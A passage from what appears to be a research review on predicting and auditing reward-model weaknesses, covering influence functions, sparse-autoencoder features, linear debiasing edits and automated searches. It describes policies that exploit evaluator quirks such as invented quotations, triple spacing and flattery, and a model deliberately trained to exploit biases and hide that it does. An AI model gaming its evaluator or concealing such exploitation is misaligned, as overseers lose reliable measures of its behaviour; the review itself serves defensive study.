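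These figures may overstate the role of chance, because the ten layers trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate and may have kept much of their random starting weights. They may also understate it, because the layers shared one set of internal states, which could differ between separately fine-tuned models. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that current public reward models disagreed about half of the examples when each selected the best part of a dataset. Those models had different training data and methods, so the disagreement can't be attributed to seeds.

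Seeds seem to matter less for what training explicitly teaches. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three current chat models on mixtures of Democratic and Republican views, using five training methods and three seeds each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with Democratic views typically had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.01 to 0.08. The study measured this in policies, not reward models, and on topics the training had covered, where even an underspecified procedure should give consistent results. Deng and colleagues note that repeated runs of one recipe can begin reward hacking at different times, so they forecast a range of times instead of a single one.

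Repeating the pretraining half of the experiment at current model sizes would be very expensive. Smaller sets of models are available, including the 15 T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues released. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides another set, with ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes. It found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions, but it didn't test reward models.

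The fine-tuning half would take far less compute and matters more to most developers. Someone could train ten reward models from one current chat model on the same 100,000 pairs, changing only the seed, and test each on the same counterfactual pairs. The results would show, for example, whether a preference for false details like the Skywork model's comes from the training recipe or is particular to one trained model.

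## Predicting weaknesses from a model's internal representations

A trained reward model's weights determine which responses it will overrate, whether the cause was the training recipe or the random seed. Its scores reveal a weakness only when someone tries a response that triggers it, so researchers have looked for weaknesses in the model's internal state, the list of numbers h that the network produces as it processes a response.

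Much of this work treats a feature such as hedging as a *direction*, a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in the model's internal representation h. If p is a direction with length 1, the dot product p·h measures how strongly the feature registers in a response. A base model has such directions before it sees any preference data, so a forecaster can use some of these methods before the reward model exists. Counterfactual pairs can already measure any weakness that someone has identified, so these methods would be most useful for finding new ones.

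### Predicting the effect of training in advance

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal states that represents a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers can find one by averaging the model's internal states over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't. A forecaster could then measure how far a training set lies along that direction, and the farther it lies, the more of the trait they would expect in the trained model.

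Such a forecast covers only traits that someone has thought of. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) looks for signs of unintended behaviour in the training data itself, without using purpose-made pairs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) projects the earlier model's internal states onto 150 random directions, then fits a regression to predict how well aligned the model's answers will be after fine-tuning. This avoids having to choose the directions, but researchers must still decide what to predict.

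*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests a forecast of this kind against training runs. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. The researchers used the model's weights before fine-tuning to estimate how training would shift its behaviour on many test items. They then fine-tuned the model with three seeds and measured the actual shift at six checkpoints. Across groups of test items, the estimated and measured shifts had a correlation of 0.785 to 0.800, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The correlation was as strong after 20 steps as after 375, so the starting model had largely determined how this training would shift behaviour.

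Those runs trained language models, but a similar estimate is easy to work out for a reward model. Suppose the added layer starts with all its weights at zero and only that layer is trained. Every response then scores zero, every preference pair counts equally, and the first training step sets the weights in proportion to

m = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) over the preference pairs.

Let a be the average difference in internal state between the two versions in a set of counterfactual pairs. After that first step, the extra reward the model gives for the feature is proportional to m·a. In an invented example with two numbers per state, m is (0.2, 0.1), adding a list changes the state by (0, 2), and adding jargon changes it by (−0.5, 0.3). The products are 0.2 for lists and −0.07 for jargon, so the forecast is that lists will raise the reward and jargon will lower it slightly.

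This forecast needs only the base model, the preference data and some edited responses. It has the same flaw as counting labels, since m also includes features that tend to accompany good answers, and later training steps may correct the first step. Training the lower layers also changes the internal states. A forecaster without a list of suspected exploits could use m to score a large pool of ordinary responses and read the highest-scoring ones.

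### Tracing errors back to preference pairs

An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to reward models. For preference pair i they estimate

influence(i) = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the pair's loss and L is the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists a change. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. Because the calculation needs a trained reward model, it explains a weakness after the fact, though a developer can still use it to repair the data before any policy training.

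Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate it. They also compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and calculating their influence then took a minute and a half.

One test of the method used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with 6.56% of the labels changed to favour the longer response. The reward model was an 8B Llama model trained on these pairs. The trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was concise. An altered pair had a higher influence than an unaltered one 80% of the time. In a similar test with labels changed to favour flattery, the figure was 71%, compared with about 60% for other statistical methods.

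The method also found bad labels that nobody had planted. Human annotators checked the 100 pairs in the original data that the method ranked as most harmful to the preference for concise answers. They judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They agreed with 38 of the flagged labels, so deleting every flagged pair would also remove good data.

The trusted set determines which bias the method finds. A set aimed at concise answers worked better than a general one, and comparisons from a different dataset lowered the success rate on length bias from 80% to 62%. A developer can therefore use influence functions to confirm a suspected bias and find its source, but has to suspect the bias first. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, so a developer worried about invented details could write 50 in which the plain, accurate answer wins, then read the training pairs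 that push the evaluator toward the opposite preference.

Other researchers have used influence functions for broader purposes. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that filtering out noisy pairs improved reward models, but it doesn't target a named bias. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) calculates how much each training example contributed to a reward model's scores for policies' outputs, to explain why training changed the policies' trustworthiness.

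### What sparse features turned up

Sparse autoencoders come closer to a search for weaknesses that doesn't require guessing them in advance. Researchers can train one on a reward model's internal states, as others have trained them on embeddings of preference data, and only afterwards work out what each feature means. Exhaustive token search doesn't require guesses either, but it is practical only for one-token replies.

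In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) studied a reward model built on GPT-J, an early open language model, and trained on HH-RLHF. They fitted an autoencoder with about 32,000 features to each of six layers. Removing every feature individually would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's effect on the score, selected the 300 with the largest estimated effects, and removed those one at a time. They then wrote short responses to test their interpretations of the features.

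The reward model scored an honest "I don't know" below an irrelevant remark about the capital of France. It also penalized web addresses, gave a correct answer a higher score if the assistant added "Thank you. No problem!", and rewarded telling users that they were right.

Researchers already knew that reward models favor agreement, but nobody had thought to look for a bonus when the assistant thanks itself. Riggs believed, without having checked, that the assistant never used the phrase that way in the preference data, so counting it there would probably have found nothing. Counting would have revealed the penalty for web addresses, though. A reader commenting on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained a web address and 199 in which only the chosen one did. A reward model that learned this skew exactly would subtract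 log(940/199), or about 1.6 points, from a response containing a web address. The same calculation for "I don't know", with counts of 230 and 165, gives a penalty of only 0.3 points. Such counts are easy to make once someone knows what to count, and the sparse features showed what to try.

Removing the features narrowed the score gaps between the test responses but usually didn't close them, so other parts of the network also contributed. Features that responded to film titles and famous names led to no exploit. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000. Riggs also considers the reward model poor. Another reader pointed out that developers already find such quirks by reading high-scoring responses, and the report doesn't compare its method with that simpler one. No one trained a policy to see whether it would learn to exploit these quirks.

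Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model, which they call SARM. They fitted an autoencoder to a middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the layers above it, and trained the rest on preference pairs. The score is then a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ its weight. Anyone can read the weights before a policy is trained. The largest version scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, against 71.8 for an older Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters, so this openness need not make a reward model less accurate.

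The weights help a forecaster only if the features are named accurately. GPT-4o named each feature after reading passages that activated it. It labelled one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations", but one of that feature's passages is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature responds to that line in general, a policy could raise its score by ending every answer with it, and a forecaster who read only the name would miss this. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this possibility, but they did use the features to raise scores for safe responses, with little effect on other scores.

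Two related projects select features by comparing chosen and rejected responses. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study safety data. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes an existing autoencoder for a chat model and picks the 128 features that are more often active in chosen responses and the 128 more often active in rejected ones. It then trains a small network to score a response from its position along those features' directions. *SparseRM* was designed to produce an efficient and accurate reward model, but a forecaster could use its selection step, which requires no finished reward model, to list what annotators seem to favour. The forecaster would still need counterfactual pairs and a trusted reference to decide which items on the list are weaknesses.

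### Removing a bias with a linear edit

Fein and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with a named bias and looking for its direction in a finished reward model. For hedging, their procedure was as follows:

1. Write two versions of many answers, one that opens by admitting uncertainty and one that states the answer directly.
2. Run both through the reward model and record the final internal state h, just before the added layer.
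3. Subtract the average state of the direct versions from that of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction p.
4. For any new response, remove the part of its state that lies along p, giving h′ = h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, nothing along p remains.
5. Pass h′ to the added layer to get the corrected score.

If the added layer has weights w, the corrected score is

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p).

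The last factor, w·p, gives the sign and strength of the feature's effect on the reward model's score. If it is zero, the edit leaves the score unchanged, however clearly the model represents hedging. Suppose w is (1, 0.5), p is (0, 1), and two equally good responses have states (2, 3) and (2, 1). Their scores are 3.5 and 2.5 before the edit, and both are 2 afterwards.

For the counterfactual pairs that define p, w·p is the average score difference R(A) divided by the length of the average difference in state. The direction p therefore can't reveal a bias that those pairs would have missed. It does add a way to remove the bias and a test of whether one correction works on other questions.

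The table shows the results for three edits. The length gap is accuracy with a long-winded correct answer minus accuracy with a concise one, in percentage points. The hedging penalty is the drop in accuracy, also in points, when the correct answer is hedged. Confidence match, which should be high, is the correlation between the preferred confidence label and accuracy.

| Reward model | Length gap, before → after | Hedging penalty, before → after | Confidence match, before → after |
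|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 0.18 → 0.39 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 0.27 → 0.10 |
| DeBERTa | 34.2 → 0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 0.00 → 0.04 |

The hedging edit worked on every model. The length edit worked on all but the Llama-based Skywork model, which improved only slightly. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell by less than a point. Removing the confidence directions doubled the match for the larger Qwen-based model but more than halved it for both Llama-based models. Fein and colleagues suggest that the Llama-based models' preferences among confidence labels already reflected real knowledge, which the edit removed along with the bias. At half strength, the edit slightly improved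 the match for both Llama-based models.

The edit worked less well for agreement with the user. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, removing the agreement direction cut how often the Qwen-based 8B model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, it adopted that answer in only 16.8% of cases, down from 57.0%. Harmful and helpful deference apparently share a direction. A forecaster can summarize a length bias in one number, but a single number for agreement would therefore combine both kinds of deference.

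Fein and colleagues also report two biases that they describe as new in reward models. When a question listed the possible answers in a sentence, the four newer models tended to favour the one listed first. The Llama-based Skywork model was 24 points more accurate on mathematics when the correct answer came first than when it came last, but it showed no gap on BIG-bench. A policy might learn to pick the first option when it is unsure. The second bias concerns writing style. All five models' scores rose or fell with how predictable a response was to particular language models, relative to a panel of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

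The researchers found both biases by guessing that they might exist and testing the scores, not by examining the model's internal states. They then tried the linear edit on position bias, with partial success. They argue that style is too entangled with content for such an edit to work.

An edit can also worsen a bias on prompts unlike those used to build it. The Allen Institute's model penalized long answers in mathematics, so the length edit made its scores more favourable to long answers. On the varied prompts of *RewardBench 2*, the model already favoured longer responses, and the edit raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended correction, but it would give a policy trained on general instructions more reward for needless length. When they used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to general instructions,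 they built new length directions from similar prompts. With these directions, the average absolute correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons instead of a direction. They chose five style features in advance, including length, bold type and exclamation marks, and found the neurons whose activity tracked each feature most closely. They then fixed those neurons, which were mostly in early layers, at their median values, changing less than 2% of the network. On the hard cases of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model but fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other.

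### Choosing which bias to correct

Both kinds of edit require someone to decide which bias matters for the prompts at hand. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, automated that choice for a fixed list of features, which includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emojis. Their method changes the weights of the added layer:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C,

where C is the direction for one feature and λ the strength of the edit. If C has length 1 and λ equals α, this gives the same scores as the edit by Fein and colleagues. The difference lies in how the method finds C and λ.

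The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on differences between the internal states of chosen and rejected responses. Each item on the list must have one autoencoder feature that follows it. The researchers enforce this with measurements such as word counts and with deliberately rewritten responses. C is the direction in which the internal state varies with that feature. The method then picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the possible edits by how strongly the scores depend on each feature and how much each edit would change them. This ranking requires responses and scores but no preference labels.

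The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five reward models on three tests of resistance to bias. Guessing would score 50% on each test. The retrained models were fine-tuned further with an existing method for reducing bias.

| Test | Original | Retrained | Several edits combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard cases | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
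| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The edits gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. On Arena-StyleConflict, where people preferred the less stylish response, the gain was large but only brought the models up to chance.

The method corrects only weaknesses listed in advance, so it can't discover new kinds, but it can predict which known ones will matter on new prompts. On JudgeBiasBench, the edits it selected included the most helpful one in 86% of cases. With only 100 responses from each part of a dataset, its selection matched the one it made with all the responses 89% of the time. Ranking known weaknesses this way would help with those that appear only on some prompts, such as the Skywork model's preference for lists in how-to guides.

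Two further comparisons suggest that weaknesses are hard to identify directly from a list of sparse features. The best-matching autoencoder features had an average correlation of 0.26 with the listed attributes without the extra supervision, compared with 0.55 with it. Single edits gained 6 to 16 points along C but less than one point along the autoencoder's own output directions, so a feature that describes a response well may not point in the direction that the score depends on.

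Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two policies against one of the reward models, a 7B Mistral model, using its scores from before and after editing. With the original scores, the average answer from a small Qwen policy grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited scores, it grew only to 285, and a Claude model rated the answers slightly better. A small Llama policy became more flattering under the original scores and less so under the edited ones. The policies had evidently been exploiting the patterns in the scores that the edits removed.

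The main evaluation tracked quality, verbosity and flattery, but not overconfidence, which replaced length in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments. They reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

### A feature inside the policy

Researchers can also look for signs of exploitation inside a trained policy. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Anthropic to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it does so. They first trained a 70B Llama chat model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used direct preference optimization to favor responses that exploited the biases, and trained the model not to admit to exploiting them. After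 this training, the model almost never revealed its aim when questioned.

The researchers ran an autoencoder built for the original Llama model on the finished policy and examined the 20 features most active at the start of its replies. One was active wherever the policy exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, urging the user to vote or putting a country's population in brackets. It also responded to the documents that described the biases. In the original model, the feature had responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so nobody would have predicted its new role from its earlier meaning.

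This method inspects the policy rather than the evaluator. Here there was no flawed reward model to inspect, since the biases were fictional ones described in the documents, and a separate classifier counted how many of them each response exploited. With a real evaluator, a developer could read the passages where such a feature is active and list suspected weaknesses, including ones nobody had named, but only after a policy had learned to exploit them. Sheshadri and colleagues did not ask auditors to try this, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the hidden aim.

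## Finding weaknesses by testing a finished evaluator

Anyone who can send responses to an evaluator and read its scores can look for its weaknesses, even without access to its weights. It is hard to identify the right features to test. Many features that seem to explain the scores turn out to have no effect on them, and an audit has to rule those out too.

### An automated search

Wang and colleagues automated both jobs for the Skywork reward model. They chose 20 kinds of request, such as help with Python code or the assistant's opinion of a politician, and had language models write the prompts. They searched each kind separately, because an evaluator may reward a feature in only one kind of answer.

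Six open chat models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored their answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and suggested features that might explain the ranking. Its instructions didn't mention reward-model biases, because that might have led it to repeat published ones. The researchers also reversed the scores so that the language model would look for faults in answers the reward model had scored highly. They merged similar suggestions and kept 64.

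The researchers then tested and varied the features over five rounds. In each round, GPT-5 mini edited answers to add each feature, the reward model scored the versions with and without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which version was better. The researchers kept the features that best combined a large gain in score with an unfavorable judgment from Claude. A language model then wrote four variations of each remaining feature for the next round. After the fifth round, about ten features remained for each topic.

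Those features then had to pass tests on new prompts, with edits by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as well as GPT-5 mini. The researchers removed near-duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates. On a final set of unseen prompts, a candidate counted as a weakness only if the reward model clearly favored it and the judge clearly penalized it. Each condition had to hold for at least two of the three editing models. Ten of the 17 candidates met both conditions.

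The table shows seven of the candidates. Score gains are for edits by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok, in that order.

| Prompts about | Added feature | Gain in score | Judge prefers it | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2% | Yes |
| Events that never happened | Unsourced quotation from a named official | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 8–18% | Yes |
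| The assistant's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 11–12% | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 17–26% | Yes |
| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 21–57% | Yes |
| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50% | No |
| Ideas for TikTok videos | Long bullet points | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 18–33% | No |

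Liu and colleagues had reported a high score for this reward model on RM-Bench, which tests for style bias, so a model can do well on such a test and still have many undiscovered weaknesses.

The search reached triple spacing partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the language model suggested spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The variation after that, extra space between words, raised it by 0.91. A search that kept only features with a positive effect would have abandoned this line of variations in the first round.

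After the search turned up the invented quotations, the researchers suspected a broader preference for invented detail and wrote a description of that feature themselves. That description led to the 2.52-point gain for false details mentioned earlier, about twice the gain from a quotation. An automated search may therefore find a special case of a larger weakness, and someone still has to read the edited answers to see what the evaluator is responding to.

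### What the search can miss

Triple spacing raised the reward model's score by 2.37 points in answers about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 in workplace emails. The average effect over all 20 topics was only 0.07 points, so an audit that pooled them would probably have missed these effects. It would probably also have missed the preference for lists, which the model favoured only in how-to guides. Across varied prompts, bold type was the only one of seven formats it favoured. Testing narrow topics separately reveals such preferences, but someone has to choose which topics to test.

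To see what else the search might miss, the researchers planted biases of known strength. They used one ordinary reward model as both the evaluator and the reference. When a response had a chosen feature, they added a fixed bonus to the evaluator's score and subtracted the same amount from the reference's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. The planted features were section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure". The test covered only the step in which a language model suggests features.

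The language model could still suggest the "Sure" openings when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. It did best when some sampled answers had a feature and others lacked it, and much worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so the margins of error are wide.

When the language model names a planted feature from such a faint signal in the scores, it is probably drawing on what it already knows about chatbot answers. All three planted features are familiar ones, so the test is weak evidence that the search would find something unusual like a preference for goblins.

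Variation helps with features that are absent from every sample, as triple spacing was. The researchers compared three ways of dividing 320 candidates per topic, running each only once. Five rounds with four variations each did best, followed by three rounds with eight, then a single large batch. They also looked for undesirable sparse features that raise the score. This was less successful, but they think it deserves more study.

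### Training a model to explain the scores

An alternative is to train a language model to explain a reward model's choice between any two responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for three reward models. GPT-4o first wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. Each explanation had to name one specific behaviour that an editor could add or remove.

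The researchers then tested the small model's explanations against the reward model. They added the behaviour each explanation described to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one explanation was that the higher-scoring response answers directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct answer from the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

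Explanations that passed both tests became the chosen examples in a round of direct preference optimization, and an equal number that didn't became the rejected ones. After this training, 38% to 48% of explanations for new pairs passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the size of the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's own explanations. The standard is low because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass.

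A behaviour that raises the score may also make the response better, as the direct answer about cattle did. To find possible weaknesses, He and colleagues used pairs that people had also compared. They kept an explanation only if it had passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the people. From 50 pairs scored by a 7B Mistral reward model, they identified six suspected weaknesses: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, widening the scope, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two suggest that the model rewards both sounding sure and stating uncertainty precisely, as in "roughly 80–90% confidence", a pattern that a single measure of confidence could easily miss.

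The explainer had some help finding these weaknesses. Its instructions listed examples of possible shortcuts, such as unnecessary length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation. About a fifth of its training pairs came from two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, one of them made for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Most of the six weaknesses resemble one of these examples or patterns, so the results show that the method can make familiar suspicions more precise, but there is less evidence that it can find unfamiliar weaknesses.

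Whereas the linear edits remove a bias from a finished model, He and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models by retraining them. They took ordinary preference pairs and inserted a suspected weakness into the rejected response. After GPT-4o checked the pairs, between 528 and 811 remained for each reward model. They mixed these with the same number of unaltered pairs. As a control, they trained another copy on an equal amount of ordinary data. The table shows accuracy in percent on two tests of resistance to bias.

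| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

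In the control, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the gain on RewardHackBench for every model. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain for the FsfairX and Mistral models. They added less than half a point on either test for the Skywork model. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than two points for all three models. The researchers didn't train policies against the repaired models.

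### When an edit changes more than one thing

Both methods depend on edits that change a single feature. In the table of candidates from the automated search, long bullet points raised the reward model's score by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini wrote them and by 0.27 when Claude Haiku did, so the reward model must have been responding to something else in GPT-5 mini's edits. Yet when Wang and colleagues had a language model rate whether the edits changed only what was necessary, at least 95% of those from each editing model scored 9 or 10 out of 10. An edit can evidently get a high rating and still contain other changes that a reward model rewards.

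The search probably adds to the problem because it used only GPT-5 mini's edits to decide which features to keep. It would tend to keep features that looked more effective because of other changes GPT-5 mini happened to make. GPT-5 mini's edits produced the largest gain for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. Requiring the gain to also appear with a second model's edits guards against the worst cases.

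It doesn't guard against a change that every editor makes. In several of the published examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence about mental health support or the mistakes that get people caught. Editors were told to keep roughly the same length, but one added sentence can more than triple an answer that short. The reward model may simply give higher scores to refusals that offer something further. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

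Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a way to cancel some unwanted changes, which is to edit twice. Start with a response y that lacks the feature. Let y₁ be the version after a language model adds the feature, and y₁₀ the version after the model takes it out again. The usual estimate of the feature's effect and the corrected one are

usual: r(x, y₁) − r(x, y)  corrected: r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁₀).

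If the editing model also fixes spelling whenever it touches a text, y₁ and y₁₀ both have correct spelling, and the difference cancels.

They tested this on film reviews, adding typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the true effect is close to zero. But GPT-4o corrected the errors while changing the opening, which made an opening vowel appear to lower the score in the usual estimate, and the apparent effect grew as the errors became more common. One garbled review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o changed its first word, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o changed it back. The corrected estimate remained near zero at every error rate.

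The correction also changed the results for real reward models, where length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of longer and shorter responses suggested. Reber and colleagues think reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Policies could still learn to ramble, because a policy can also learn whatever usually accompanies length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double editing, but Wang and colleagues compared edited answers with the originals to save money, so their estimates lack this protection.

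Double editing works only if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. Adding a sentence to a refusal lengthens it and removing the sentence shortens it, so double editing would not remove the effect of length. Nor can any such test find high-scoring text that no named feature describes. For example, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading reward models score some meaningless text above good reference answers.

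### Relying on a judge as the reference

An audit reports only the weaknesses that its reference penalises. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the three commercial judges, one of them an earlier Claude model, chose the flattering version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same preference, the automated search would discard many kinds of flattery as harmless. The search did find one form, in which the assistant praises a conspiracy theorist's vigilance as responsible scepticism, but it might miss milder flattery.

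The judge may also favour text written by models from its own family. For 11 of the 17 candidates, it favoured the added feature most when Claude Haiku had made the edit. This could be due to such a bias, or Claude Haiku's edits could be better.

An audit can also miss a weakness when the judge is indifferent. Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised its score by about 0.9 points with all three editing models, one of the most consistent results in the study. The phrase didn't count as a weakness because the judge had no preference either way. But a 0.9-point lead corresponds to a predicted 71% chance that people would prefer the answer with the phrase, and a policy could add it to every answer. An audit that compared this prediction with the judge's preference rate, instead of checking only whether the judge objected, would have reported the phrase.

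People could check the final candidates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Doing the same for 17 candidates would take 5,100 judgments, compared with 96,000 for the 320 features the automated search considers on one topic.

A reward model can pass a test for a bias and still select for it. Hahm and colleagues used counterfactual pairs, in which only one version of a response mentioned "AI", to test their own reward model on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the version with "AI" 76.9% of the time, so the test exposed its bias. But the four outside reward models that passed this test still selected for "AI", as described earlier.

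### What provenance could add

The automated search is weakest at finding features that the sampled answers don't contain, and an evaluator's training history could supply them. For example, counting labels in the preference data can reveal a penalty for web addresses even if no sampled answer includes a web address. If the base model does badly at mathematics, testers have a reason to try confident wrong calculations early. They can also use the history to choose which topics to examine, such as those with few preference pairs.

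A ranked list of candidate weaknesses is useful only if it beats a generic one. Suppose an auditor has 40 candidate features, eight of which are real weaknesses, and can test only ten. Testing ten at random would find two weaknesses on average, and testing the top ten from a standard list of well-known biases, such as length and flattery, might find four. If the top ten from a list based on the evaluator's training history include five, that list finds three more than random testing but only one more than the standard list.

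None of these audits compares a search guided by provenance with an unguided one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest, connecting counterfactual test results to skews in the training data, but it tests five well-known features instead of using the data to decide what to look for. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes quick tests for common biases. In these tests, a Skywork model penalized confident and formatted responses, while another open reward model, ArmoRM, rewarded both. The paper suggests that Skywork's training recipe may explain its results. But each comparison used only two pairs, and Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork models they tested penalized hedging, so the difference in how the two models treat confidence may not be real.

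A fair comparison could use the automated search, which can already give each strategy the same number of candidates. One version would start from features ranked by provenance, another from a generic list of known biases, and a third from scored samples alone. They would be compared by how many weaknesses each confirmed on unseen prompts, over several evaluators and repeated runs. Human auditors could also be compared. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which four teams investigated the model that their bias-exploiting policy copies. The same format would work for an evaluator if some teams received its training history and others only its scores.

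Even a successful list of predicted exploits shouldn't take up the whole testing budget. Nothing obvious in the Skywork model's base, data or loss would have led anyone to test triple spaces, and the search found them only because there was room to follow up a typing error.

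## When a policy learns to use a weakness

An audit can list many features that an evaluator overrates, but the developer still has to guess which of them a policy will learn to use in training. To forecast exploits from the evaluator's training history, we have to assume that the policy will learn to use the weaknesses we can explain. Whether it does depends on the evaluator's scores, but also on what the policy already writes, how hard its tasks are and how the developer trains it.

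### When optimization makes a feature more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the optimized policy and work out when a feature of responses will spread. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt that have the feature. Optimization with drift penalty λ changes that share by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

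where m₁ is the average of exp(score / λ) over the starting policy's responses with the feature, m₀ is the same average over those without it, and Z is the average over all of them. The feature spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimization is weak, the change is roughly p(1 − p) times the gap in average score, divided by λ.

For a rare feature, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the feature's early growth depends on how often the policy produces it multiplied by how much the evaluator favours it. Lyu and colleagues used a very similar product to predict which worthless answer a policy would exploit first.

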